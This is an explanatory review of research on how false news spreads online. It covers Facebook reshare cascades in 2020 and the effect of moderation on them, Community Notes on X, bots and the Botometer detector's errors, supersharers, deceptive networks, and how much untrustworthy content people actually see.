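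Facebook's log of reshare clicks is more reliable than the trees inferred for Twitter, but it has some gaps. Copying and pasting a post starts a new cascade, and a person who sees a friend's reshare but clicks through to the original appears to have got it directly from the author. About 49% of the cascades also had missing links because they passed through users who were under 18 or outside the United States. These cascades had a median structural virality of 3.35, compared with 2.83 for the rest, but this difference is small compared with the one between false posts and others.

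Facebook also counts views. Among posts by Pages, 24.4% reached 100,000 views, but only 10.6% of the false ones did. Among posts by users, 8.2% reached that number, compared with 2.7% of the false ones. False posts were less likely to reach a large audience than other posts from the same kind of account, which a count of reshares would not have shown.

Meta paid for the study, and its employees did much of the analysis. The academics had the final say over the text, and Meta had agreed in advance not to block publication because of the findings.

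### Typical posts and giant ones

The supplement by González-Bailón and colleagues gives these figures for posts with at least 100 reshares:

| | False | Political | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean size (reshares) | 682 | 697 | 919 |
| Median size | 247 | 214 | 215 |
| Size that the top 5% exceeded | 1,145 | 2,092 | 2,477 |
| Median depth | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Median maximum breadth | 53 | 134 | 125 |
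| Median structural virality | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

On Facebook, the typical false post got slightly more reshares than the typical political post, but far fewer false posts became very large. On Twitter, by contrast, falsehood's lead was greatest among the biggest cascades. The Facebook figures leave out posts with fewer than 100 reshares, so they don't show whether false posts were more likely than others to reach that number.

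Size matching hardly changed the differences in shape. False posts still had a median depth of 11, compared with 4 for political posts and 5 for all posts of the same size. They took longer to reach a given number of reshares, but they got deeper about twice as fast. We would expect this if a few friends at a time passed false posts along, while other posts reached large audiences directly from a Page.

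Much of this difference seems to come from who posted the falsehoods. Users made 89% of the large false posts, and users' posts tend to spread through longer chains of reshares than Pages' posts, whatever the subject. Users' posts had a median depth of 9 and a median structural virality of 6.0, compared with 4 and 2.5 for Pages' posts.

Comparing the few posts that fact-checkers rated true with those they rated false comes closest to repeating the 2018 study. The two groups had almost the same mean depth (12.5 for true posts and 12.2 for false) and structural virality (7.6 and 7.7). Among posts of equal size, the true ones were slightly deeper. Long chains may therefore be typical of the posts that fact-checkers examine, true or false, which would fit Juul and Ugander's result for Twitter.

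False posts had the higher median, at 247 reshares to 187 for true posts, but true posts had the higher mean, at 1,626 to 682. I would not put much weight on either comparison, because a few very widely shared posts can dominate the mean of such a small group, and nobody knows why fact-checkers chose those roughly 2,000 posts.

The answer also changes with the comparison group. González-Bailón and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the type of account, the subject and the people who reshared the post. In that model, a "false" rating was the second-strongest positive predictor of size. The model uses the logarithm of size, so it mostly reflects ordinary posts. The median for all large posts by users was 192 reshares, compared with 247 for false posts, but the mean was higher for users' posts (1,150) than for false ones (682). Some of the controls, such as the average age of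 the people who reshared, partly result from how a post spread, which makes the regression harder to interpret.

### How Facebook held false posts back

Once a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook showed it lower in people's feeds, covered it with a warning and stopped recommending it. The company also applied the rating to matching posts, so a new copy of an old hoax could face these penalties early. The study therefore measured how large false posts grew under these penalties. The penalties may have mattered less for new claims, because posts grow most in their first 24 hours and fact-checkers often take longer than that.

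Another bias works in the opposite direction. Facebook used signals that probably reflect a post's reach to decide what to send to fact-checkers, which would make false posts look more successful than they were. Outsiders can't tell which bias was larger.

Facebook's strikes policy restricted users less than Pages and groups, which may be one reason users started so many of the large false posts. Facebook also exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking, so some prominent falsehoods may count as ordinary political posts.

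Finally, Facebook introduced dozens of emergency measures around the election, which it called "break the glass" measures. From October 9, for example, it slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation. On November 5 it began to demote posts by users who had recently shared several debunked claims. It withdrew many of the measures by December 10 and brought some back after the attack on the Capitol on January 6. The mean sizes of large posts changed as follows:

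| Period | False | Political | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1 to October 8 | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| October 9 to December 10 (emergency measures) | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| December 11 to 31 | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January (emergency measures) | 534 | 645 | 798 |

Before the emergency measures, false posts averaged more reshares than political posts, so their lower average for the whole period (682, against 697 for political posts) comes from the months that followed.

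The number of large false posts also fell, by about 90% between July 1 and December 1, compared with about 70% for political posts and 30% for all posts. Daily views of large false posts fell from around 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. In December, after Facebook withdrew many of the measures, the number of large false posts rose about tenfold.

This timing is good evidence that moderation reduced the spread of falsehood, especially since interest in politics should have been growing before the election. But it doesn't show how large the effect was, because the decline began in July, months before the emergency measures, and González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook made other changes it never disclosed. Views of false posts also jumped the day after the election, while measures were in force. The January figures are less reliable because the data end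 before some posts had stopped spreading.

### What a correction does to reposting

Researchers can measure the effect of moderation more precisely when it reaches some posts and not others. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) does this for X, using 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which volunteers had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of these posts after other volunteers rated the notes helpful.

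The researchers compared each post that had a visible note with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared. Suppose a post had 1,000 reposts when its note went up. If two posts without visible notes had followed similar paths to 800 and 1,200 reposts, each could get half the weight. Their average growth over the next 48 hours would be an estimate of how much the first post would have grown without its note. The real comparisons also matched posts on views, likes, replies and the shape of the cascade.

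| | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. The average post would have had 2,234 reposts without its note, and judging by the figures, about three-quarters of those came before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. Late notes seemed to draw some new attention to old posts, which got more views and replies than expected.

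Posts whose notes never appeared may be less clearly false than the others, so they might spread differently. But the researchers' conclusions didn't change when they used only posts whose hidden notes had scored well. They also ran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour early and found no effect in that hour, as expected, since no note was visible yet. Another team studied the same months with a different method and estimated that notes cut later reposts by 46 to 55%. The delay before notes appeared may help explain why Chuai and colleagues found no drop in the spread of misleading tweets when Twitter first made notes public.

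Notes also changed the shape of cascades. Among posts that gained the same number of reposts after the note, those with notes had shallower and less structurally viral cascades but were just as broad. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* suggests that notes have less influence on an author's own followers, who may share the author's views or feel some loyalty, than on people who get the post through others. On Facebook, by contrast, penalties on Pages probably made falsehood spread through longer chains. The shape of a false post's cascade can therefore depend on how the platform moderates it, and software trained on one platform to recognize falsehood by the shape of its cascades could easily fail on another.

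### Anger on Weibo

*Anger makes fake news viral online* (Chuai and Zhao, 2020) found the same pattern on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. False posts got more reposts than true ones, spread faster and had higher structural virality. The sample contained 22,479 posts from 2011 to 2016 that Weibo's official committee had flagged as false, and 10,000 posts from verified users that the committee had not flagged.

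These groups are not alike. About 96% of the true posts came from accounts with at least 1,000 followers, compared with 37% of the false ones. The counts in the supplement allow a comparison within each size of account:

| Followers | False posts with at least 10 reposts | True posts with at least 10 reposts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 or more | 58% | 18% |

True posts got fewer reposts even though they had larger audiences. But falsehood's advantage is almost entirely among accounts with many followers. This could be a real effect or come from how posts entered the sample. Chuai and Zhao write that the committee tends to notice false posts after they have spread widely, while the true posts could be routine announcements that nobody had a reason to examine. Many of the false posts were obscure, however, so the committee did not look only at posts that had spread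 widely.

Chuai and Zhao's emotional analysis improves on the 2018 study's by scoring the words of the posts instead of the replies. False posts contained more anger and less joy than true ones. False posts in which anger's share of the emotional words was 10 percentage points higher, and joy's 10 points lower, got about six more reposts. The researchers call this a causal effect, but they didn't vary the anger in any post, and their model explains only about 8% of the variation in reposts of false news. The result fits McLoughlin and colleagues' finding about outrage but adds little to the evidence on cause.

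### The same person's posts on seven platforms

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn, Truth Social, Gab and GETTR. The researchers gave each website a quality score from 0 to 1, which combined ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, but did not check any claims themselves. Infowars scored close to 0, Breitbart about 0.25, Fox News about 0.5, *The New York Times* about 0.75 and Reuters about 1.

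They then asked whether the *same person* got more likes and reshares when linking to a low-quality site. An invented example shows why they compared posts by the same person. Rosa, who has a large following, gets 200 likes and reshares for a post with a high-quality link and 214 for one with a low-quality link. Sam, who has a small following, gets 10 and 10.7. Rosa shares nine high-quality links and one low-quality link, and Sam does the reverse. Each of them does 7% better with low-quality links, but high-quality links average 181 likes and reshares and low-quality links only 31, mainly because Rosa is more popular and shared most of the high-quality links.

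The researchers dealt with this by giving every user a separate baseline:

log₁₀(1 + engagement) = αᵤ + βq

Here engagement is likes plus reshares, αᵤ is the baseline for user u, and q is the quality of the site. If β is negative, a user's low-quality links get more engagement than their high-quality links. The baseline accounts for everything about a user that stays the same from post to post, such as a large following or a talent for catchy phrasing.

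β was negative on all seven platforms. Pooling the platforms, a user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. This is a small advantage compared with the 2018 study, in which false cascades averaged about five times as many users as true ones. People also posted far more links to high-quality sites, so those links still got more engagement in total.

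Ranking algorithms can't fully explain the result, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. On X, the only platform with data on views, low-quality links also got more views, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as for engagement.

The pattern seems to come more from the weak performance of a few famous outlets, including *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters, than from any special success of low-quality sites. Paywalls don't explain this, because the result held when Mosleh and colleagues controlled for them. People may often have seen the big outlets' stories already, which would fit the idea that novelty encourages sharing, but the researchers did not test this.

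Comparing posts by the same person can't rule out that people link to dubious sites mainly when a story is unusually exciting. People who always link to sites of similar quality also have little influence on the 7% estimate, so it mostly describes people who link to both dubious and reliable sites.

Platforms can differ greatly in which political news gets more engagement. Conservative news did better on platforms where most news was conservative, and liberal news did better where most news was liberal. Low-quality sites were more common on the right-leaning platforms, but their posts got slightly more engagement than those from other sites on both kinds of platform.

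### Definitions and platforms

*The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2020) studied posts about the pandemic on Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Gab. The platforms differed in how much material came from questionable sources, but that material spread in much the same way as material from reliable sources.

| Study | Platform and sample | What counted as false | What spread further |
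| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friggeri and colleagues (2014) | Facebook, photos with rumors listed on Snopes | A claim that Snopes rated false | True rumors (163 shares per upload, against 108) |
| Chuai and Zhao | Weibo, 32,479 posts | A post that Weibo's committee flagged | False posts |
| Cinelli and colleagues (2020) | Five platforms, posts about COVID-19 | Material from a questionable source | Neither |
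| González-Bailón and colleagues | Facebook, 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares | A post that fact-checkers rated false | Other posts on average, but the typical false post did slightly better |
| Mosleh and colleagues | Seven platforms, nearly 11 million posts | No false category; a quality score for the linked site | Low-quality links, by about 7% for the same user |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measured (third column). False claims and low-quality sources overlapped little in the Facebook data. González-Bailón and colleagues also labeled sources untrustworthy if fact-checkers had rated at least two of their posts or links false. About 7.8% of large posts came from or linked to such a source, while only 0.9% were themselves rated false. Only about 16,000 of the 114,000 posts rated false had an untrustworthy source, largely because the label did not apply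 to personal accounts. A researcher who defined misinformation by its source would have missed 86% of the posts rated false, and more than 98% of the posts they counted would not have been rated false.

The result for seven platforms therefore can't confirm that false claims outspread true ones. Low-quality sites publish many accurate stories, and some of these could get extra engagement because they are lurid. The complaint that earlier researchers looked only at disputed news doesn't apply to this study, which includes every link to a rated site that the researchers could find.

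Whether falsehood does better than truth seems to depend less on the platform than on the definitions and samples studies use. Mosleh and colleagues applied one definition to seven platforms and found the same direction on each. On Twitter alone, false claims spread further in the 2018 data, but misleading tweets spread less in the Birdwatch data. Platforms matter more for how much low-quality news circulates and, judging from Facebook, for the speed and shape of its spread. But Facebook was not one of the seven, so nobody has compared it with the others using the same definition.

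### What outsiders can still check

Researchers concentrated on Twitter partly because its data were easy to get (Dolan, 2025, *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*). But X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

Meta now offers researchers a Content Library, but Mosleh and colleagues did not use it because it covered only public groups and pages, and its download limits would have kept them from collecting a full month of posts. A study with those restrictions could not repeat the Facebook result. In 2020, such a study would have missed most of the large false posts, because users had started 89% of them on their own profiles.

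University researchers can apply to reanalyze the data from the 2020 study, but those data end a few months before Facebook extended its strikes policy to personal accounts, so they can't show whether the long chains became less common afterward. Meta kept the details of its emergency measures secret, saying that disclosure could make them less effective in future, so the academics had to piece together a timeline from a leaked congressional memo, news reports and a book.

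Community Notes is easier to study because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that decides which notes appear. Outsiders still can't tell what share of misleading posts get a note, because they would need access to all posts on X and a way to identify the misleading ones.

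## Who does the spreading: bots, ordinary users and a few heavy sharers

Outsiders also can't see whether a person or a program runs an account, so it is hard to tell who spreads falsehood. Vosoughi and colleagues wrote that false news spreads further "because humans, not robots, are more likely to spread it". Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018) reported that the result surprised Roy, who had expected bots to play a bigger part. It also quoted Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, who warned against underestimating bots. Menczer's group had built the bot detector that the 2018 study relied on, and its own research suggested that bots mattered much more.

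### Taking the bots out of the 2018 data

The detector, then called BotOrNot and later Botometer, gives each account a score from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a bot. Vosoughi and colleagues removed every account that scored 0.5 or more, which was 13.2% of the total. Such accounts were somewhat more common in false cascades (14.0%) than in true ones (10.0%). The counts in the supplement to *The spread of true and false news online* show how often a cascade got at least one retweet in this main analysis and in the study's other checks on bots:

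| What the researchers removed | Accounts flagged | False cascades retweeted | True cascades retweeted | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | none | 48.1% | 31.9% | 16 |
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more (main analysis) | 13.2% | 38.6% | 25.2% | 13 |
| The same accounts and all cascades they started | 13.2% | 31.9% | 20.8% | 11 |
| Accounts scoring 0.4 or more | 27% | 26.0% | 20.6% | 5 |
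| Accounts scoring 0.3 or more | 54% | 25.5% | 19.3% | 6 |
| Accounts that a second detector flagged | 11.1% | 37.4% | 21.1% | 16 |

False news leads in every row, so the bots these detectors can find don't explain the whole difference. But lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the lead by more than half. Vosoughi and colleagues say that their results do not depend on the detector's sensitivity, which is true of the direction of the difference but not its size.

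There are two ways to read the smaller gap. Many bots may score between 0.4 and 0.5, in which case the main analysis left in a lot of automated help for falsehood. Or the lower threshold may remove real people who share many false stories. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, although a threshold of 0.3 flags more than half of all accounts, and most of those were probably people. Falsehood's lead among the giant cascades is sturdier. Even at 0.3, the largest false cascade had 35,139 users and the largest true one 1,053. (The supplement gives a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of only 0.021 for cascade size at this threshold, but its own counts imply at least 0.06.)

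Bots seem to have helped false news somewhat more than true news, so the claim that they sped up both about equally needs some care. Removing the bots lowered the supplement's measure of cascade size by 26% for false news and 24% for true news, but that measure is the average *logarithm* of size. In numbers of users, the typical false cascade shrank by about 22% and the typical true one by about 13%. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which giant cascades affect less than they affect an ordinary average.) With the second detector, the falls were 25% and 19%. Most of falsehood's lead remained without bots. The typical false cascade was 49% larger than the typical true one with bots included, and 34 to 38% larger with them removed, depending on the detector.

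### Bots at the start of a story

Removing bots from the data does not remove their influence on people. Suppose someone posts a hoax and five bots retweet it within seconds. The hoax now looks popular, and 1,000 people retweet it. Removing the bots reduces the cascade from 1,006 users to 1,001, a fall of half a percent. But if those people would have ignored the hoax without the bots' early retweets, the bots caused nearly all of its spread.

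Vosoughi and colleagues' stricter check partly deals with this, because removing the cascades that bots started also removes people's retweets of those posts. Judging by the counts, bots started about 28% of the false cascades and 24% of the true ones, roughly twice their share of accounts. The check still misses cases where a bot boosted a person's post, or where someone saw a claim in a bot's post and repeated it in a new tweet.

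In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia, Menczer and colleagues (2017) looked for this kind of early influence. They collected every public tweet posted between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to an article from any of 120 low-credibility sites, a total of 13.6 million tweets and about 390,000 articles. They did not fact-check each article, but in a random sample they could verify fewer than 15%.

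In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such links, the detector flagged 6% as bots, and those accounts produced 31% of the tweets. Among the 961 most active sharers, it flagged 33%. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. They also tended to mention people with large followings, apparently hoping for a retweet. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People did most of the retweeting, but they retweeted bots as readily as they retweeted other people.

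This is consistent with bots starting an article's spread and people continuing it, but doesn't prove it. The timing evidence comes from the 1,000 most viral articles, so it doesn't show how often bots were also early to tweet articles that never spread. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether early bots make an article go viral. A site that automatically tweets its own articles, for example, would put a bot at the start of every one, successful or not. Shao and colleagues call the effect of early bots a conjecture.

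The researchers also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network. Removing the accounts that others retweeted most reduced the spread of low-credibility articles the most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing likely bots had the second-largest effect. The simulation assumes that nobody would have found the articles another way, so it probably exaggerates both effects.

The two studies are compatible because Vosoughi and colleagues measured the difference in spread between true and false stories, while Shao and colleagues studied how low-credibility articles begin to spread. If bots give true and false stories a similar early push, both will spread further and the difference between them will barely change. Shao and colleagues compared low-credibility articles only with articles from fact-checking sites, so their results can't show whether bots help falsehood more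 than ordinary news. They also point out that Vosoughi's study was limited to fact-checked stories and did not consider how bots amplify links that people had posted first.

### How a bot detector makes mistakes

Both studies depend on the same bot detector. According to Pew Research Center, which has also used it, the developers first labeled thousands of accounts as automated or not. The program extracts more than 1,000 pieces of information about each account, such as the time of day it posts, whom it follows and the mood of its tweets. It then identifies which combinations distinguish the two groups, and gives a high score to any new account that resembles the labeled bots.

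The Social Science Research Council notes that scholars have no common definition of a bot. Some mean software that writes posts and interacts with other users, while others count any account that relays content automatically. A person who uses a program to schedule posts could count as a bot or an ordinary user, depending on the definition.

The developers tested the detector by asking how often a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. The answer was about 95% of the time. This sounds reliable, but the test doesn't depend on how common bots are, and the number of false alarms does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. In a group of 10,000 accounts, it would do this:

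| Bots in the group | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 24% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |

The detector looks excellent in the first row, where the mix of accounts is close to the one its developers trained it on. In the last row, most of the accounts it flags as bots belong to people, and a researcher who trusted the flags would estimate the share of bots at 9%, nearly twice the true figure.

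*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been fairly easy to classify: those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly identified themselves as bots, and accounts that the developers had labeled. The researchers collected scores daily for three months in 2019 and weighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots. At a strict threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and the detector missed about 80% of the bots. At those rates, in a group of 10,000 accounts, it would flag about 300 of the 1,500 bots and 210 of the 8,500 people. When the people were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

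Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had classified as bots and found signs of automation in only one, who had linked her Twitter account to Facebook. Most of the others had not been tweeting. Botometer's scores were also unstable. About 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once during the three months, so whether a study counted them as bots could depend on the day it checked.

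These error rates don't carry over directly to the two Twitter studies, which used a threshold of 0.5 and earlier versions of the tool. The 2018 study also covered only English-language tweets, on which the detector works better. Mistakes are a bigger problem for Shao and colleagues' 6%, since that was only about 55 accounts, and wrongly flagging even 2% of people would produce about a third of that number. But they report that their conclusions held at other thresholds. The 2018 finding that false news outspread true news is also fairly safe, because it held with both detectors. Estimates of the exact size of bots' effect are less reliable when the claimed effect is small.

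Bot detection did improve, at least in tests. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a 2022 study of Twitter bots during the pandemic, reports that the fourth version of Botometer scored a bot higher than a person 99% of the time but still misclassified some accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who had tested the third version, accept that the fourth performs better overall, but say that it still lacks good training data for languages other than English and that its scores may still vary over time. Some newer methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike instead of judging each account alone. All these results predate accounts run by modern language models. Botometer also needs an account's recent tweets to score it, and these are harder for outsiders to get now that X charges for its data.

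### A few very busy people

Even if people do most of the spreading, a small number of them may be responsible for it. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter from August to November 2020. They counted political tweets that linked to fake news sites, meaning sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial standards to ensure accuracy. 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of these tweets.

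The heavy sharers were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average panel member. Of these sharers, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. They were more common than expected in Florida, Arizona and Texas. On average they posted 15.9 links to political news a day, compared with 0.3 for the panel as a whole, but only 2.8 of those links went to fake news sites.

Sharing of other political news was less concentrated, but about 11,200 people, or 1.7% of the panel, still posted 80% of it. Some concentration is therefore normal on Twitter, but it is unusually extreme for fake news.

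Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used Botometer and manual checks to estimate that at most 7.1% of the heavy sharers were bots. The heavy sharers also posted at ordinary times of day and used automation apps no more than others did. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, so the simplest explanation is that they repeatedly retweeted by hand.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues built their panel by matching full names and locations to voter records, which would exclude most bots from the start. Their result shows that real people can share on this scale without software, but it can't show what proportion of all the heaviest accounts on Twitter were automated. This may explain why it seems to clash with the work of Shao and colleagues, who flagged a third of the most active sharers as bots.

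About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of the heavy sharers, who supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Heavy sharers may respond to demand as well as create it. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, analyzed 30 million tweets with links to news outlets and modeled whose activity influenced whose. For traditional center and left-leaning news, the most influential accounts largely drove the activity of Clinton supporters. For fake news, by contrast, the activity of Trump supporters drove that of the top spreaders.

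A few heavy sharers can explain why so many links to dubious sites circulate, but they can't by themselves produce the giant cascades in the 2018 data. Twitter lets a user retweet a given post only once, so 2,107 heavy sharers could add at most 2,107 users to any cascade, and the largest false cascade was more than 20 times that size. The 2018 data contain about 4.5 million tweets and retweets from about 3 million people, an average of 1.5 each. Most of those people can't have shared the study's stories heavily, although a heavy sharer may have brought a story to their attention.

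### Fake accounts with real helpers

Organized groups can use ordinary people in the same way. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 49 networks that Meta had caught misleading people about who was behind their accounts. Thirteen had strategic, mostly political goals, and 36 used politics to make money. In the United States, they reached at least 37 million Facebook users (15% of active adult users) and 3 million Instagram users (2%) between June 2020 and February 2021.

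Three of the networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached across both platforms, and nearly 80% of those reached on Facebook. All three owed most of their Facebook audience to people who had no connection with them:

| Network | Saw its own accounts' posts | Saw a reshare by an unaffiliated account | Total viewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rally Forge, a US marketing firm | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 13.4 million |
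| A group in Kosovo | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 10.5 million |
| Another network seeking profit | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 9.7 million |

(Some people saw both kinds of post, so the first two columns add up to more than the total.)

Rally Forge was working for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA. Its workers wrote thousands of posts under fake profiles, posing as Americans of varied backgrounds. The Kosovo group used six fake accounts and a comedy Page it had taken over to post memes and links to sites that copied Fox News articles. Most networks had far less success, and eight reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook.

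About 2 million Facebook users reshared the networks' content. They were only 5.67% of the users who saw it, but they far outnumbered the 4,101 Facebook accounts that the networks ran. Paid promotion mattered little, since the networks paid to boost just 0.6% of their posts.

These figures concern deception about identity. A fake profile can post an accurate story, and Appel and colleagues did not measure how much of the content was false. They could study only networks that Meta had caught and kept data on, and they relied on Meta to identify each network's accounts. If Meta missed some accounts, their reshares would be counted as ordinary people's. But missed accounts could hardly explain why Rally Forge's indirect audience was ten times as large as its direct one.

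### Which humans?

Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that platforms should try to change people's behavior, for example with labels, instead of relying only on curbing bots. Their evidence supports this, since removing every bot they detected would still have left a large gap between the spread of false and true news. But if bots start a quarter of all cascades, removing them could still reduce the amount of falsehood in circulation, even if it reduced the amount of true news nearly as much.

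"Humans" is a broad category because it covers every account that scored below the bot threshold. It includes a reader who retweets one surprising story, a retiree who shares political links all day and, if the detector worked correctly, a Rally Forge worker with several fake profiles. Novelty and outrage might tempt the first to share, but they do little to explain why the other two post so much.

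The remedy depends on who is spreading the falsehood. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest limits on retweeting, which a platform could set high enough that most users would never notice them. Such limits would do little about a single false story that tens of thousands of people each retweet once. To stop that, a platform would have to influence ordinary users or act on the story before they share it. Removing fake accounts also works best early, because by the time Meta took down a network like Rally Forge's, millions of people had already seen its posts through their friends.

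## How much falsehood people see and whether it changes their minds

Rally Forge's posts reached 13.4 million Facebook users, but each of them probably saw many thousands of other posts in the same months. Falsehood can reach millions of people and still be a small part of what they see, even if they share it more readily than the truth. Exposure also depends on the number of false posts and the size of the audience their authors start with.

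Suppose people on a small network write 980 true posts and 20 false ones. Readers repost the false ones twice as often, but the true ones come from accounts with more followers. Each repost shows the post to 50 more people.

| | True posts | False posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of posts | 980 | 20 |
| Reposts per post | 10 | 20 |
| Views per post from the author's followers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Views per post from reposts | 500 | 1,000 |
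| Total views | 1,470,000 | 24,000 |

False posts each get twice as many reposts as true ones, but only 1.6% of all views. If people became twice as eager to repost falsehoods as they are now, that share would rise to 2.9%. It would also be higher on a network with more false posts, or one where the people writing them were more popular. Researchers therefore need to count what people see, but few have had the data to do it.

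### Early estimates

The first careful estimates came from the 2016 US election. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to voter records and estimated what each person could have seen from the accounts they followed. They found that 1% of people accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, found that only 8.5% of their Facebook sample had shared any link to a fake news site. They counted shares and did not measure how many people saw the links. Bruns (2026), in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, reports from a conference that data on website visits in 2016 also showed limited exposure, mostly among older adults and political partisans.

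In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and three colleagues (2020) combined data on television, computer and phone use. They estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption, or about 43 seconds for someone who spends eight hours a day with media. News of any kind made up at most 14.2%, so fake news was roughly 1% of the news people consumed.

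The 0.15% is small partly because most of what people watch is entertainment. It is also an average, so we can learn little from it about the few people who saw a great deal of fake news. And like the two 2019 studies, it is based on lists of websites, which leave out falsehoods that people write in their own posts or hear on television.

### What people saw on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) used much better data. The researchers worked with Meta to measure what appeared in the feeds of all active US adults, across 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. They classed a Facebook Page, group, website or Instagram account as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for posting content that fact-checkers rated as misinformation.

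Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. But 23% of Facebook users (about 53 million accounts) received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources on Facebook, and 11% of Instagram users (22 million accounts) received 80% of it on Instagram. On average, the heavily exposed users therefore saw about 13 times as much of this content as other users on Facebook, and about 32 times as much on Instagram.

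Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues call this exposure "highly concentrated", but it was much less concentrated than on Twitter in 2016, where 1% of people accounted for the same share. Some concentration is inevitable, because people who spend hours a day on Facebook see more of everything.

The figures for the most exposed users are more worrying. Untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14% of everything seen by the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, nearly 6 million accounts. On Instagram the figure was at least 10%. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who researches misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, reports in an article on the study that these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed Facebook users saw from Pages and groups.

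AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that most exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, and less from recommendations or reshares. This makes viral spread look less important than the 2018 Twitter study might suggest. But the 2026 study's definition covers only Pages, groups, websites and Instagram accounts, and leaves out false claims Facebook users made on their own profiles. González-Bailón and colleagues found that users started most of the large false posts on Facebook, and that those posts tended to travel from friend to friend.

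The 1.1% therefore doesn't measure how much falsehood people saw. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a study of how academics use the word "misinformation", criticizes measures based on sources because they count everything an unreliable source publishes as false and miss falsehoods from other sources. Both problems were large on Facebook, where there was little overlap between false posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. The first problem raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

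### Taking untrustworthy sources out of the feed

The same researchers tested what happens when people see less of this content. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%. Total views of such content fell by only about 54%, presumably because people still came across it elsewhere on the platforms.

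| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts a participant viewed per day | about 250 | about 1,050 |
| From untrustworthy sources, normal feed | 5.6 | 22.9 |
| From untrustworthy sources, altered feed | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Reduction over the 91 days | about 270 | about 1,120 |

The researchers had registered ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarization, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. They found no statistically significant effect on any of them. They also found none among the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

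"No measurable effect" still leaves room for a small one. Suppose 30% of people believe a false claim. With 8,000 people in each half of the experiment, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If half the participants were on each platform, the margin for one platform would be about 2 points. (Researchers can narrow it by taking account of people's earlier answers.)

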